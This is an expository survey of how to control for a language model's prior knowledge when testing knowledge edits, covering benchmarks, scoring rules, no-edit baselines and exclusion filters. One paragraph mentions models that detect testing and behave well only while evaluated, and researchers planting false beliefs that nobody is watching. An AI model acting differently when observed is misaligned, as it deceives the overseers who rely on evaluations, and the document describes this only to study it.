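# Controlling for prior knowledge when testing whether a language model has learned an edited fact

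## Edited facts and the questions that test them

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing one fact in a language model and leaving the rest alone, without retraining the whole model. The facts a model can state come from its weights, the numbers set during training. Some of those facts were wrong to begin with, and others go out of date, but retraining the model to correct them is expensive.

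Evaluators test whether an edit worked by questioning the edited model, and some of the questions have answers that should follow from the new fact. A correct answer does not prove that the edit worked, because the model may have been able to give it before the edit. Controlling for prior knowledge means identifying the correct answers the model could already give and not counting them in the edit's favour.

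### Triples and edits

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where a new object o* replaces o and the subject and relation stay the same. One of its examples is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

The same notation covers a correction, an addition and a deliberate falsehood. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) separates corrections from additions by what the model held before the edit. A "modification" replaces an object that the model already has, and an "injection" supplies one that it lacks. For a relation with a single value, such as date of birth, an injection fills an empty slot. For a relation such as sibling, it adds a name to a list, and the names already there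 should stay. The same triple can therefore be a correction for one model and an addition for another that was never trained on text about the person.

A counterfactual edit installs a false fact. This is useful for evaluation because the model may have read a true fact in training, but it can hardly have learned a falsehood made up for the test. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built the dataset CounterFact on this idea, with 21,919 records whose false objects start out with low scores compared to the true ones. Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, combines 2,000 facts that had recently entered the public database Wikidata with 2,000 false ones made by swapping in another object of the same type, so that the capital of France becomes London.

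AI safety researchers install false facts for a different purpose. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test and badly afterwards. One way around this, which Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, is to make the model believe that nobody is evaluating it. They sort their false facts partly by how strongly they conflict with what the model already believes. Some contradict strong knowledge of the world, while others concern events after the model's training data ends, about which it has no earlier belief to overcome.

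Three ways of making an edit come up most often:

- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on text that states the new fact, from a single sentence and its paraphrases up to thousands of invented documents that take the fact for granted.
- Direct weight changes compute the alteration instead of training it in. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table from subjects to their properties and rewrites a single entry. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, spreads the change over several layers and can store thousands of facts at once.
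- A prompt edit leaves the weights alone and states the fact in front of the question. Cohen and colleagues begin theirs with the words "Imagine that", and this simple device got the best overall results on their benchmark.

### What evaluators ask

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that Anna's mother is Maria. The edit is (Anna, mother, o → Maria), where o is whoever the model named as her mother before the edit, if anyone. The model also learned in training that Ben is Maria's child, or (Maria, child, Ben). This is the linked fact, an unedited fact that the test relies on. If Maria has no other children, the correct answer to the test question "Who is Anna's sibling?" is now Ben. The family example comes from Cohen and colleagues, who point out that if a model changes its answer about somebody's mother, it should also change its answer about that person's siblings.

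Around any such edit an evaluator can ask four kinds of question. The literature has several names for each.

| What the question asks for | In Anna's case | Usual names |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | Who is Anna's mother? | efficacy, reliability, rewrite accuracy |
| The edited fact in other words | What is the name of Anna's mum? | generalization, paraphrase score, rephrase accuracy |
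| A consequence of the edited fact | Who is Anna's sibling? | portability, ripple effects |
| A fact that should stay as it was | Who is Clara's mother? | specificity, locality |

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses the terms rewrite, rephrase, portability and locality, which are common in recent work. "Portability" is the loosest, because it can cover both a question that only uses another name for the subject and one that requires a step of reasoning.

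Questions about unchanged facts are harder to choose than they look, because a faulty edit usually affects closely related facts, and a question about a random fact will tend to miss the error. Meng and colleagues give the example of a model edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. A useful follow-up question is which sport Kobe Bryant plays. In the earlier work on ROME, one rival method taught a model that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and the model then said that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine too.

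Researchers began asking questions about consequences later than the other kinds. When Zhong and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the edited model recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts when asked for them directly, but answered only 7.4 per cent of the questions that needed a new fact as one step in a chain. A model can evidently repeat a fact that it cannot use, and a test limited to direct questions and paraphrases will not show this.

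### Two-hop questions and the bridge entity

Most questions about consequences are two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) define them as two triples joined end to end, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second and is not mentioned in the question.

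In the running example, the first hop leads from Anna to the bridge, Maria, and the second from Maria to Ben. This question leaves out even more than the one about Lennon, since it does not contain the word "mother" either. The model has to supply the rule that a mother's other child is a sibling. Cohen and colleagues therefore classify such cases as "logical generalization" and separate them from questions that spell out both steps, such as "What is the profession of Anna's mother?", although the chain of facts has the same shape in both.

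The edited fact can stand at either end of the chain. In Anna's case it comes first, and the answer is something the model is supposed to know already about the new object:

(Anna, mother, Maria), (Maria, child, Ben). Answer: Ben.

Now suppose the model also holds that Tom is married to Anna, and the researcher asks, "Who is the mother of Tom's wife?" Here the edited fact comes last:

(Tom, wife, Anna), (Anna, mother, Maria). Answer: Maria.

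In the question about Tom, the answer is the word that the edit installed. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) measures how much this helps after fine-tuning, using three models of seven to eight billion parameters. With plain fine-tuning, the models answered 81 to 89 per cent of questions correctly when the answer was the newly written object, but only about 30 per cent when that object was the bridge to the answer. Many of the wrong answers were the bridge itself, like answering "Maria" when asked for Anna's sibling. An average over both kinds of question can therefore make a method look better than it is, and in the set used for one of the models, 241 of 300 cases ended in the written object.

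Questions with the edit in last place are not always the easy ones. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied direct weight changes of the ROME type and found almost the opposite problem. After an edit that made Hartford the capital of Spain, the model answered "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. Their explanation is that a model recalls a fact from earlier layers when the question names the subject and from later layers when it has to work the subject out, and that these edits reach only the earlier layers. Which position is harder seems to depend on how the edit was written into the model.

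Prior knowledge is harder to control for in questions that use the edited fact first. The answer, Ben, is not part of the edit, so the model needs old knowledge to answer correctly. But old knowledge might also have produced the name without the edit.

### Three ways to mark an answer

Because there are thousands of questions, a program decides whether the model's answers are right. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, distinguish three commonly used rules for doing this.

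Token-by-token scoring is the usual rule for zsRE, an older question-answering dataset. At each position in the correct answer, the program checks whether the model rates the correct token most likely, and the score is the share of tokens that pass. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator joins the question to the correct answer and runs the model over the whole string once, which is called teacher forcing. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens instead of its own output. For example, if the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married and the answer is Horacio Coppola, the model is given "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name.

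The effect is large. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found an average success rate of 38.5 per cent under realistic conditions, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier evaluations. They changed the prompt, the stopping point and the judge as well as removing teacher forcing, but they attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and to cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, made a narrower comparison, scoring the same edited models by exact match with and without teacher forcing. Without it, the score fell from 96 to 78 per cent for the editing method AlphaEdit and from 90 to 59 per cent for another method, UltraEdit.

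The second rule compares two candidate answers. For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success if the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, P(o*) > P(o). An edit can pass even if the model would never say o*, because a third answer may be more likely than both. The rule also needs a designated wrong answer for every question, and of the four benchmarks that Pohl and colleagues examined, only CounterFact consistently provides one.

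For MQuAKE and RippleEdits, the program lets the model write freely and then searches the text for the correct answer or one of its aliases. Cohen and colleagues allow 20 tokens. Free writing is closest to how people use a language model, but the search can match text that doesn't answer the question. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model completing a sentence about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked passed because "Rome" appeared later in the text, as his supposed place of birth. Similarly, if the expected answer to a question about Anna's sibling were Ben, "Anna grew up with her cousin Ben" would count as correct. On 200 answers, the string search agreed with human raters about nine times in ten when the model wrote 24 tokens. False matches became more common as the text grew longer.

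The scoring rule can change which method ranks first. In the same study, on CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT scored 0.87 when the program compared two candidates, ahead of two methods that put the new facts in the prompt (0.80 and 0.79). When the program searched generated text instead, MEMIT scored 0.46 and the other two scored 0.51 each. Some evaluators now use a second language model to score answers, which handles synonyms better but costs more and is sensitive to how its instructions are worded.

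Even a better method of judging an answer's wording assesses only the wording. *CRANE* (2026), which deals with models that reason about images as well as text, calls an edit's undeserved pass a "Spurious Success". In one case the token-by-token score was nearly perfect, but when the model wrote freely, its reasoning mentioned the edited fact and then rejected it. Exact matching also gives full marks to a model that reaches the correct answer without using the edited fact.

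A program may mark "Ben" as correct under any of these rules, but the researcher who edited the model so that Maria is Anna's mother still has to find out whether the edit caused this answer or the same model would have produced it without the edit.

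## How a model can pass the test without the edit

To check whether a model would pass without the edit, the researcher asks the same model the question with and without the edit and grades both answers the same way. If the model names Ben as Anna's sibling both times, the answer after the edit is a false pass, which is a correct answer that the model would have given without the edit.

A false pass does not mean that the edit failed, since the edited model may now get to Ben by way of Maria.

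The researcher has to mark the model's answers against the answer that is correct after the edit, both before and after editing. The unedited model's score on the same test questions with the same marking is the no-edit baseline. Pohl and colleagues measured this for GPT-J by searching the unedited model's text for the new answers, and it got 5 per cent right. Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions before editing, but that figure is not a no-edit baseline, because they marked the answers against the old facts to see how well the model could follow a chain of facts in the first place.

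### The four outcomes

Marking each question before and after the edit gives four possible results.

| Before the edit | After the edit | What this shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Editing changed the answer to the correct one | Whether the model combined the new fact with the linked fact, or hit on "Ben" through a word association or a guess |
| Right | Right | The model did not need the edit to answer (a false pass, if the answer should follow from the edit) | Whether the edit worked at all |
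| Wrong | Wrong | The edit did not lead to the correct answer | Whether the model lacks the new fact, or has it but does not know that Ben is Maria's child |
| Right | Wrong | Editing cost the model a correct answer | Whether the new fact is in place; a model that now answers "Maria" may well have learned it |

Papers often give only the average score before and after, and the averages merge these outcomes. Call the answers that went from wrong to right "gained", those that were right both times "kept", and those that went from right to wrong "lost". Then, as shares of all questions:

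score after the edit = gained + kept

no-edit baseline = kept + lost

difference = gained − lost

Subtracting the baseline from the final score does not give the share of answers that the edit produced. A method that gains 20 correct answers in 100 and loses 20 others has a difference of zero, the same as a method that does nothing.

The average scores before and after the edit put limits on the number of false passes. The share of questions the model answered correctly both times cannot be larger than the smaller score, or less than the sum of the two scores minus one. If a model scores 0.30 before the edit and 0.80 after it, it answered between 0.10 and 0.30 of all questions correctly both times. To get an exact figure, the researcher has to compare the answers question by question.

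### Facts the model already had

The simplest explanation for a false pass is that the model knew the edited fact before the edit. If its training text said that Anna's mother is Maria, it could already combine this with what it knew about Ben. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on three common editing datasets before making any edits. It scored 47.4 per cent on a set of recent Wikidata facts, 37.5 per cent on zsRE and 61.4 per cent on WikiBio, a biographical set. After editing with ROME, the scores were 96 to 97 per cent. Someone who saw only the later scores would credit ROME with many answers that the model could already give.

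The score on recent facts is surprising, since those facts should be new to the model. Cohen and colleagues built the set by sampling Wikidata entries modified in the 250 days after July 2022, but a new entry can record an old fact. If a volunteer added the mother of a nineteenth-century politician in that period, a model's training data could already have mentioned her. Later models also have more of the set's "recent" facts in their training data.

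zsRE began as a collection of questions with true answers for testing reading comprehension, and each edit gives the model the true answer. For example, one edit states that Bethlehem Steel built the USS Leedstown. A model may have learned this in training, and it can then answer the direct question, the paraphrase and any question about a consequence without the edit. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that standard benchmarks often test changes to which the model already assigned a high probability, and this was one of their reasons for building CounterFact from false statements.

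Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) scored 22.2 per cent on the edited facts of zsRE. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports zsRE scores of 22 per cent for unedited GPT-J and 31 per cent for unedited Qwen2.5-7B, a newer open model. On CounterFact, the same two models scored 0.4 and 1.1 per cent. Singh also ran 1,689 trials with questions from CounterFact, MQuAKE and WikiUpdate, in which the system could apply the edit or let the model answer from its own knowledge. The model's own knowledge produced the correct answer in 19 trials.

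A model can also learn the consequence of a fact without learning the fact itself. Articles about Anna may mention her brother Ben but never name her mother. The model then fails the question "Who is Anna's mother?", so the edit seems to supply something new, but the model can already name Ben as her brother. Testing the model beforehand only on the edited fact would miss this.

Huang and colleagues collected facts that each of three models got wrong, so that its score on direct questions was zero, and wrote questions of two to six steps that started from those facts. The unedited models still answered some of the longer questions correctly. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the final answers. Some correct answers may also have been guesses. For example, the researchers' sample chain starts with the founder of Amazon, and the answer to its six-step question is "United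 States", which is easy to guess. With most editing methods, the edited model scored lower on these questions than the unedited one. Stating the fact in the prompt was the only method that improved the score, and the improvement was marginal.

If Ben is Anna's sibling, Anna is Ben's sibling. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to write test questions. After an edit that makes Ben the sibling of Anna, an evaluator can ask for the sibling of Ben, and a correct answer looks as if the model inferred it from the edit. But according to Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", and changing both takes two edits. So if Ben is better known than Anna, the model may have learned from articles about him that his sister is Anna, yet have no answer when asked for Anna's sibling.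 Before the edit, it would then fail the direct question and pass the reversed one.

The edit "Anna's mother is Maria" also has an inverse, "Anna is Maria's child", although "mother" is not symmetric. A model trained on a biography of Maria may list Anna among her children but be unable to name Anna's mother.

### Questions whose answer stays the same

A model that has only the old fact can still give the correct answer if the old and new facts both lead to it. For example, suppose an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. The answer to "What is the nationality of the British prime minister?" is "British" for both men, so a model passes even if it still has Johnson in office.

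A model can pass the test without the edit even when the edited fact is false, because objects of the same type have many properties in common. For example, after an edit that makes London the capital of France, a model that still gives Paris as the capital will get the capital's continent right, since both cities are in Europe. Cohen and colleagues write two-hop questions of this kind from the Wikidata facts about the new object, and they don't describe checking whether the old object would have given a different answer.

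How often the old and new answers coincide depends on the property. If a share p_i of the possible objects has value i, and the old and new objects are drawn independently from that pool, their values match with probability Σ p_i². For example, if 60 per cent of the objects have one value, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent a third, the probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. For a property with hundreds of evenly spread values, such as a birthday, it is close to zero. A model that hasn't learned the edit is therefore much more likely to pass on questions about continents, languages and citizenship than on questions about dates or spouses.

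For MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, Zhong and colleagues keep an edit only if it changes the answer at the end of the chain. This removes cases where the old and new answers are the same according to Wikidata, but it cannot remove cases where a model reaches the new answer through its own mistakes. If a model wrongly believes that Anna's mother is Elena, and Elena also has a child called Ben, it will pass without the edit even though the old and new answers in the answer key differ.

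Finally, some questions have answers that the edit should not change, such as the one about Clara's mother, and an unedited model passes these by design. For them, "right both times" is the desired result. The unedited model's score depends on the marking method. Huang and colleagues count how many answers stay the same, so an unedited model would automatically score 100 per cent. Meng and colleagues check whether the model prefers the true object to the false one, and unedited GPT-J passed 83.0 per cent of the time.

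These questions inflate the overall score when an evaluator averages them with the others. On CounterFact, unedited GPT-J scored 16.3 per cent on the edited facts, 18.6 per cent on paraphrases and 83.0 per cent on neighbouring facts, which gives a plain mean of 39.3 per cent. Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which stays low when any one score is low. For the same three scores, it is 23.6 per cent.

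### What unedited models score

Pohl and colleagues ran unedited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on 2,048 examples from each of the four main datasets. They compared the results with those of four editors, each handling 16 edits at a time. One was MEMIT, and another was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The other two put facts in the prompt, either all 16 or the four that a search program ranked closest to the question. The ranges in the table run from the worst editor to the best.

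| Dataset | Marking | GPT-J, no edit | GPT-J, four editors | GPT-2 XL, no edit | GPT-2 XL, four editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | token by token | 0.278 | 0.727–0.764 | 0.239 | 0.495–0.724 |
| zsRE | text search | 0.066 | 0.619–0.656 | 0.049 | 0.322–0.619 |
| CounterFact | token by token | 0.095 | 0.312–0.391 | 0.072 | 0.205–0.330 |
| CounterFact | two candidates | 0.614 | 0.688–0.866 | 0.596 | 0.680–0.779 |
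| CounterFact | text search | 0.200 | 0.442–0.511 | 0.135 | 0.291–0.444 |
| MQuAKE | token by token | 0.204 | 0.211–0.345 | 0.189 | 0.081–0.334 |
| MQuAKE | text search | 0.050 | 0.133–0.213 | 0.060 | 0.076–0.325 |
| RippleEdits | token by token | 0.353 | 0.502–0.626 | 0.374 | 0.377–0.632 |
| RippleEdits | text search | 0.543 | 0.475–0.537 | 0.562 | 0.391–0.542 |

The zsRE figures suggest that the unedited GPT-J knew fewer of the answers than its token-by-token score of 0.278 implies. That score was more than a third of what the edited models got. But when the unedited model had to write the answer itself, it was right only 6.6 per cent of the time, so false passes can account for at most about a tenth of the edited models' passes. Much of the 0.278 is probably partial credit for finishing answers whose beginnings the program had supplied. Larger and newer models will know more of the complete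 answers.

An unedited model can get most of the 0.614 on CounterFact without believing the dataset's false facts. Choosing at random between two candidates would score 0.5, and the average includes questions about neighbouring facts, on which an unedited model does well. It also includes questions about people for whom the new object was already correct. For example, one edit has the composer Leonardo Balada working in Paris instead of Pittsburgh, and a test question then asks where Salvador Dalí worked. The correct answer is "Paris", which a model can give without the edit.

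MQuAKE's low score with text search is roughly as expected, since the edits are false and the old and new answers differ. The remaining 5 per cent must come from guesses, from factual errors the model had already learned that happen to lead to the new answer, or from false matches in the generated text. With token-by-token marking, MEMIT on GPT-J scored 0.211, barely above the 0.204 scored with no edit.

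A no-edit score can also expose a simple mistake. In EasyEdit, a software toolkit for knowledge editing, one setting restores the original weights before the editing function finishes. As Singh points out, a researcher who generates answers after that is testing the unedited model. A score near zero would reveal the mistake on CounterFact, but on zsRE an unedited model scores 0.2 or 0.3, which could be mistaken for the score of a weak editing method.

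### Why the unedited model came first on RippleEdits

RippleEdits marks answers by text search. By this method, unedited GPT-J scored 0.543, and the four editors scored between 0.475 and 0.537. Unedited GPT-2 XL also beat all four editors. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that GPT-J already knew the answers to about half of the questions and that editing made the models less accurate.

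Pohl and colleagues point to the benchmark's "forgetfulness" questions, which the unedited model gets right by design. These seem to be the questions that Cohen and colleagues call Preservation. For instance, if an edit gives the musician Prince another sibling, the model should still be able to name the sister he had before. But these questions make up only about 2 per cent of the total, because there is about one for every two edits and each edit has 19 to 27 questions.

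A larger group, called Relation Specificity, covers other facts about the same subject, such as who Prince's mother is. Together, the two types whose answers the edit should not change make up 21 per cent of the questions in the subset of recent facts, 22 per cent in the random subset and 32 per cent in the one about popular subjects. Pohl and colleagues drew equally from the three subsets, so these types make up about a quarter of their questions. Even if GPT-J had answered all of these correctly, they would contribute about 0.25 to its score of 0.543, or 0.33 if the average gave all six question types equal weight. The paper does not break the scores down by type, but on either weighting at least 0.2 has to come from the other four types, whose answers should follow from the edit: logical consequences, two-hop questions with the edited fact in first or last place, and questions that use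 another name for the subject.

The other possible explanation is the benchmark's filter. Cohen and colleagues drop edits that failed and questions for which the unedited model cannot produce the original facts. Before asking about someone's new siblings, for example, they check that the model can name the children of the new mother. For GPT-J, this left about 2,300 of 4,000 edits, and about a third of the questions in two of the three subsets. Such a filter raises the no-edit score because the unedited model correctly answers every remaining question about an unchanged fact.

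Pohl and colleagues do not mention applying the filter, and they probably did not apply it in full. They started from 4,655 "viable examples", a single figure for both models, whereas the filter leaves a different set for each combination of model and editor. However, they also say that unedited models score 100 per cent on forgetfulness questions, which would be true only if somebody had selected those questions based on what the model knew.

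Without the filter, the question types explain even less. Singh tested unedited GPT-J on 100 edits from RippleEdits, also by searching generated text. It scored only 0.170 on facts that should stay the same, because it did not know most of them. It scored 0.026 on consequences of the edit and 0.074 overall. At those rates, a set with one quarter unchanged facts would give a score of about 0.06. The model is the same in both evaluations, so the gap between 0.074 and 0.543 must come from how they selected and marked their questions. False matches may be one cause. When Pohl and colleagues marked token by token, the unedited model dropped to 0.353, even though this gives partial credit, and all four editors scored higher. The 0.543 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-J already knew the consequences of the edits.

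The editors scored low at least partly because they had to handle 16 edits at once. With one edit at a time, both methods that put facts in the prompt reached 0.729 on GPT-J, far above the unedited model, so the irrelevant facts in the longer prompts had evidently caused many wrong answers. LoRA reached 0.575, but MEMIT stayed below the baseline, at 0.463.

For MEMIT with 16 edits, the averages barely narrow down the number of false passes. It scored 0.475 against a baseline of 0.543, so the share of questions answered correctly both times could be anything from 0.018 to 0.475. The edits may therefore have caused nearly all of its passes or none of them.

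Scoring each question type separately makes such results easier to interpret. In Singh's tests, unedited Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.152 on RippleEdits, slightly above ROME (0.145) and WISE (0.142), which keeps edits in a side memory. ROME raised the score on consequences of the edit from 0.043 to 0.165 but lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.372 to 0.107. WISE changed both scores much less, to 0.051 and 0.325.

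## Removing questions the model already answers

The most direct way to keep false passes out of a score is to drop the questions that could produce them. An exclusion filter does this in five steps:

1. Put the test question to the unedited model, in the same words and with the same settings that the edited model will get later.
2. Mark the answer against the one that should be correct after the edit.
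3. Drop the question if the answer is right.
4. Edit the model.
5. Put the remaining questions to the edited model and score its answers.

The evaluator drops the question if the unedited model already names Ben as Anna's sibling. If the model gives another name or none, the evaluator keeps the question, so a later answer of "Ben" is at least a change from the original answer.

The no-edit baseline on the remaining questions is zero, because the evaluator has removed everything the unedited model got right. This holds only if the evaluator marks answers the same way in steps 2 and 5. On zsRE, Pohl and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J scored 0.066 by text search but 0.278 token by token. If an evaluator filtered by text search and then scored token by token, the dropped questions could account for at most 0.066 of the 0.278, so the unedited model would still score at least (0.278 − 0.066)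 / (1 − 0.066) = 0.23 on the remaining questions.

### Three scores from the same answers

The success rate after filtering is a conditional proportion. It is the share of questions the model answers correctly after the edit, among those it answered wrongly before. If "gained" again stands for answers that went from wrong to right, and "missed" for those that were wrong both times, then

filtered rate = P(right after | wrong before) = gained / (gained + missed) = gained / (1 − no-edit baseline)

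Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly before an edit and 50 after it, and 25 of them both times. The other counts follow:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Three different scores come out of this table.

| Score | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
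| Raw score | 50 / 100 | 50% | How often the edited model is right |
| Before–after difference | 50 / 100 − 30 / 100 | 20 points | How much more often the model is right than before, net of the answers it lost |
| Filtered rate | 25 / 70 | 36% | How often the model is right after the edit on questions it had got wrong |

Someone who only wants to use the edited model needs the raw score, and someone deciding whether to replace the old model with it needs the difference. The filtered rate is the most useful of the three for judging the editing method, because the raw score includes 25 answers the model already had before the edit.

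The filter also hides that the edited model gets five of the 30 dropped questions wrong, although it answered them correctly before the edit. An evaluator can show this loss by also reporting the share of dropped questions the model still gets right, here 25/30, or 83 per cent. The average of the two rates, weighted by the number of questions, is the raw score: 0.7 × 25/70 + 0.3 × 25/30 = 0.5.

The averages before and after the edit, 30 and 50 per cent, are not enough to work out the filtered rate. With 100 questions, if the model kept all 30 of its earlier correct answers, it gained 20 new ones, and the rate is 20 / 70, or 29 per cent. If it lost all 30, it gained 50, and the rate is 50 / 70, or 71 per cent. The lower figure is still useful because anyone can calculate it from a published table, by dividing the difference between the two averages by the share of questions the unedited model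 got wrong.

Some evaluators instead divide the change in score by the baseline. *VLKEB* (2024), a benchmark for editing models that handle images as well as text, reports multi-hop results this way, using the unedited model's score as the baseline. In the example that would be (50 − 30) / 30, a 67 per cent improvement. This accounts for prior knowledge without dropping any questions, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is small, since going from 2 correct answers to 4 counts as a 100 per cent improvement.

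### HalluEditBench

Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing datasets did not ensure that a model answered incorrectly before it was edited. Unedited Llama2-7B scored between 37 and 61 per cent on three of those datasets, which supports their argument. Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, removes questions about the edited fact that the model already answers correctly.

"Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?" starts with 143,557 Wikidata triples on 26 topics and removes those where the same subject and relation have more than one object. Canada, for example, has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, so a model that answers "Greece" when the answer key has "India" is not wrong. The paper then turns the remaining triples into questions, tests three models on them, and keeps the questions where a model's answer does not match the key. This gives 12,619 errors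 for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B, from which the paper samples about 2,000 per model. Each model needs its own set because one model may know a fact that another gets wrong.

Some methods did much worse on these questions than on the older datasets. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, scored between 99.98 and 100 per cent on all three older datasets, but on HalluEditBench it corrected only about 60 per cent of the errors of Llama2-7B and Mistral. Huang and colleagues fairly conclude that the older scores were misleading, but the filter alone cannot explain the drop. Models edited with FT-M answered almost every question in the older datasets correctly, including those they had got wrong before, so filtering those datasets would have left the scores at practically 100 per cent. Either the new facts were harder to install or the marking was stricter.

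The filter can greatly lower a weak method's score. FT-L, another form of fine-tuning, raised Llama2-7B's raw score on the recent Wikidata facts from 47.4 to 56.3 per cent. If the model kept its earlier correct answers, FT-L corrected only 17 per cent of the errors (8.9 / 52.6).

### QAEdit

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three ordinary question-answering datasets. They, too, tested each model only on questions it had got wrong. The filter left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b, removing between a third and almost half of the set. To test 1,000 edits in a row, they chose questions that all the unedited models had got wrong.

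Editing methods average 38.5 per cent with realistic marking and 96.8 per cent with the older marking. The filter explains none of this 58-point gap, because both averages cover the same six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat and the same filtered questions. The gap comes from how the researchers prompted the model and marked its answers. FT-M scored 100 per cent with the older marking and 61.1 per cent with the realistic one. The lower score is close to its result on HalluEditBench, so marking may explain the drop there as well, although Yang and colleagues list HalluEditBench among the studies that used teacher forcing.

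To see the effect of question choice, one has to hold the marking constant. With realistic marking, the methods averaged 38.9 per cent on QAEdit, 43.8 on zsRE and 55.7 on CounterFact across all three models. Prior knowledge cannot be the main reason for the 17-point gap between QAEdit and CounterFact. CounterFact's edits are false statements that unedited models almost never produce, so filtering out questions the models already answered would have removed very few. Prior knowledge could partly explain the 5-point gap between QAEdit and zsRE, since Yang and colleagues did not filter zsRE, but these two datasets also differ in what they ask about.

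The filter may still have affected the average on QAEdit. Llama-2-7b-chat could already answer 34 per cent of the full set. If the researchers had kept those questions, and editing had not spoiled any of the model's correct answers, the average would have been 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.385, or about 59 per cent. That is an upper limit, because some of the six methods would surely have spoiled many of those answers.

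### Newer models and older datasets

An evaluator has to repeat the filter for every model, and the need grows as datasets age. *MixSD* (2026) lists pretraining contamination among the factors that can still distort results on zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Even false facts can become familiar to a later model, because a published list of counterfactual edits can end up in its training data.

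According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, researchers in this field typically avoid the latest models for this reason. The paper's own experiments, from January 2026, use GPT2-XL, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This precaution is crude because it leaves open whether the methods work on the models people now use, and it does not remove the facts the older models already knew. The exclusion filter handles both problems, provided enough questions remain.

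Researchers who fine-tune models on new facts use the same idea. *PALoRA* (2026) takes the facts it teaches only from trivia questions labeled "Unknown", meaning that the base model could not reliably answer them. A single wrong answer does not show that the model lacks a fact, since it may be due to chance.

### Why checking the edited fact is not enough

HalluEditBench guarantees that the model failed the direct question about a fact, but not that it would fail other questions about the same fact. Huang and colleagues report that the unedited models could already answer some of the paraphrases, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, questions that reversed subject and object, and questions involving longer chains of facts.

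One of their examples shows how this can happen. Llama3-8B answered "Vincenzo" instead of Giovanni Agnelli when asked who founded Fiat, so the fact passed the filter. The two-step question built on it asks for the nationality of Fiat's founder, and the three-step question asks for the capital of that person's country. A model that names "Vincenzo" as the founder can still answer "Italian" and "Rome". After the edit, those answers would count as successful reasoning from the corrected fact.

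In the running example, the evaluator therefore has to put the sibling question itself to the unedited model. Checking only that question leaves a different gap, however. Suppose the unedited model knows that Maria is Anna's mother but cannot name a sibling. After the edit it answers "Ben". This is a real improvement, and the filter rightly keeps the question, but the model did not learn a new fact. The edit may only have strengthened one it already had, or made it easier to use. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason from newly learned facts should drop a case if the unedited model answers either question correctly. (Whether it also knows that Ben is Maria's child is a separate check, which works the other way round: there the model has to be right.)

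A benchmark for code editing comes close to this double check. Programming libraries sometimes retire a function and tell users to call a newer one, but models trained on old code go on suggesting the old function. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) edits a model only when the model produces the outdated call. It then tests whether the correction carries over to other code where the unedited model produced the same call. The paper criticises an earlier benchmark, CLMEEval, for setting a target, such as a particular plotting command, without first checking whether the model would have written it anyway.

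Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, used both a spot check on a sample and a filter on individual cases. They fine-tuned models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database, then asked questions that combine two of those facts. For example, one question combines the facts that the protein IGFBP3 occurs in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model must name the drug that targets the proteins that occur in the embryo.

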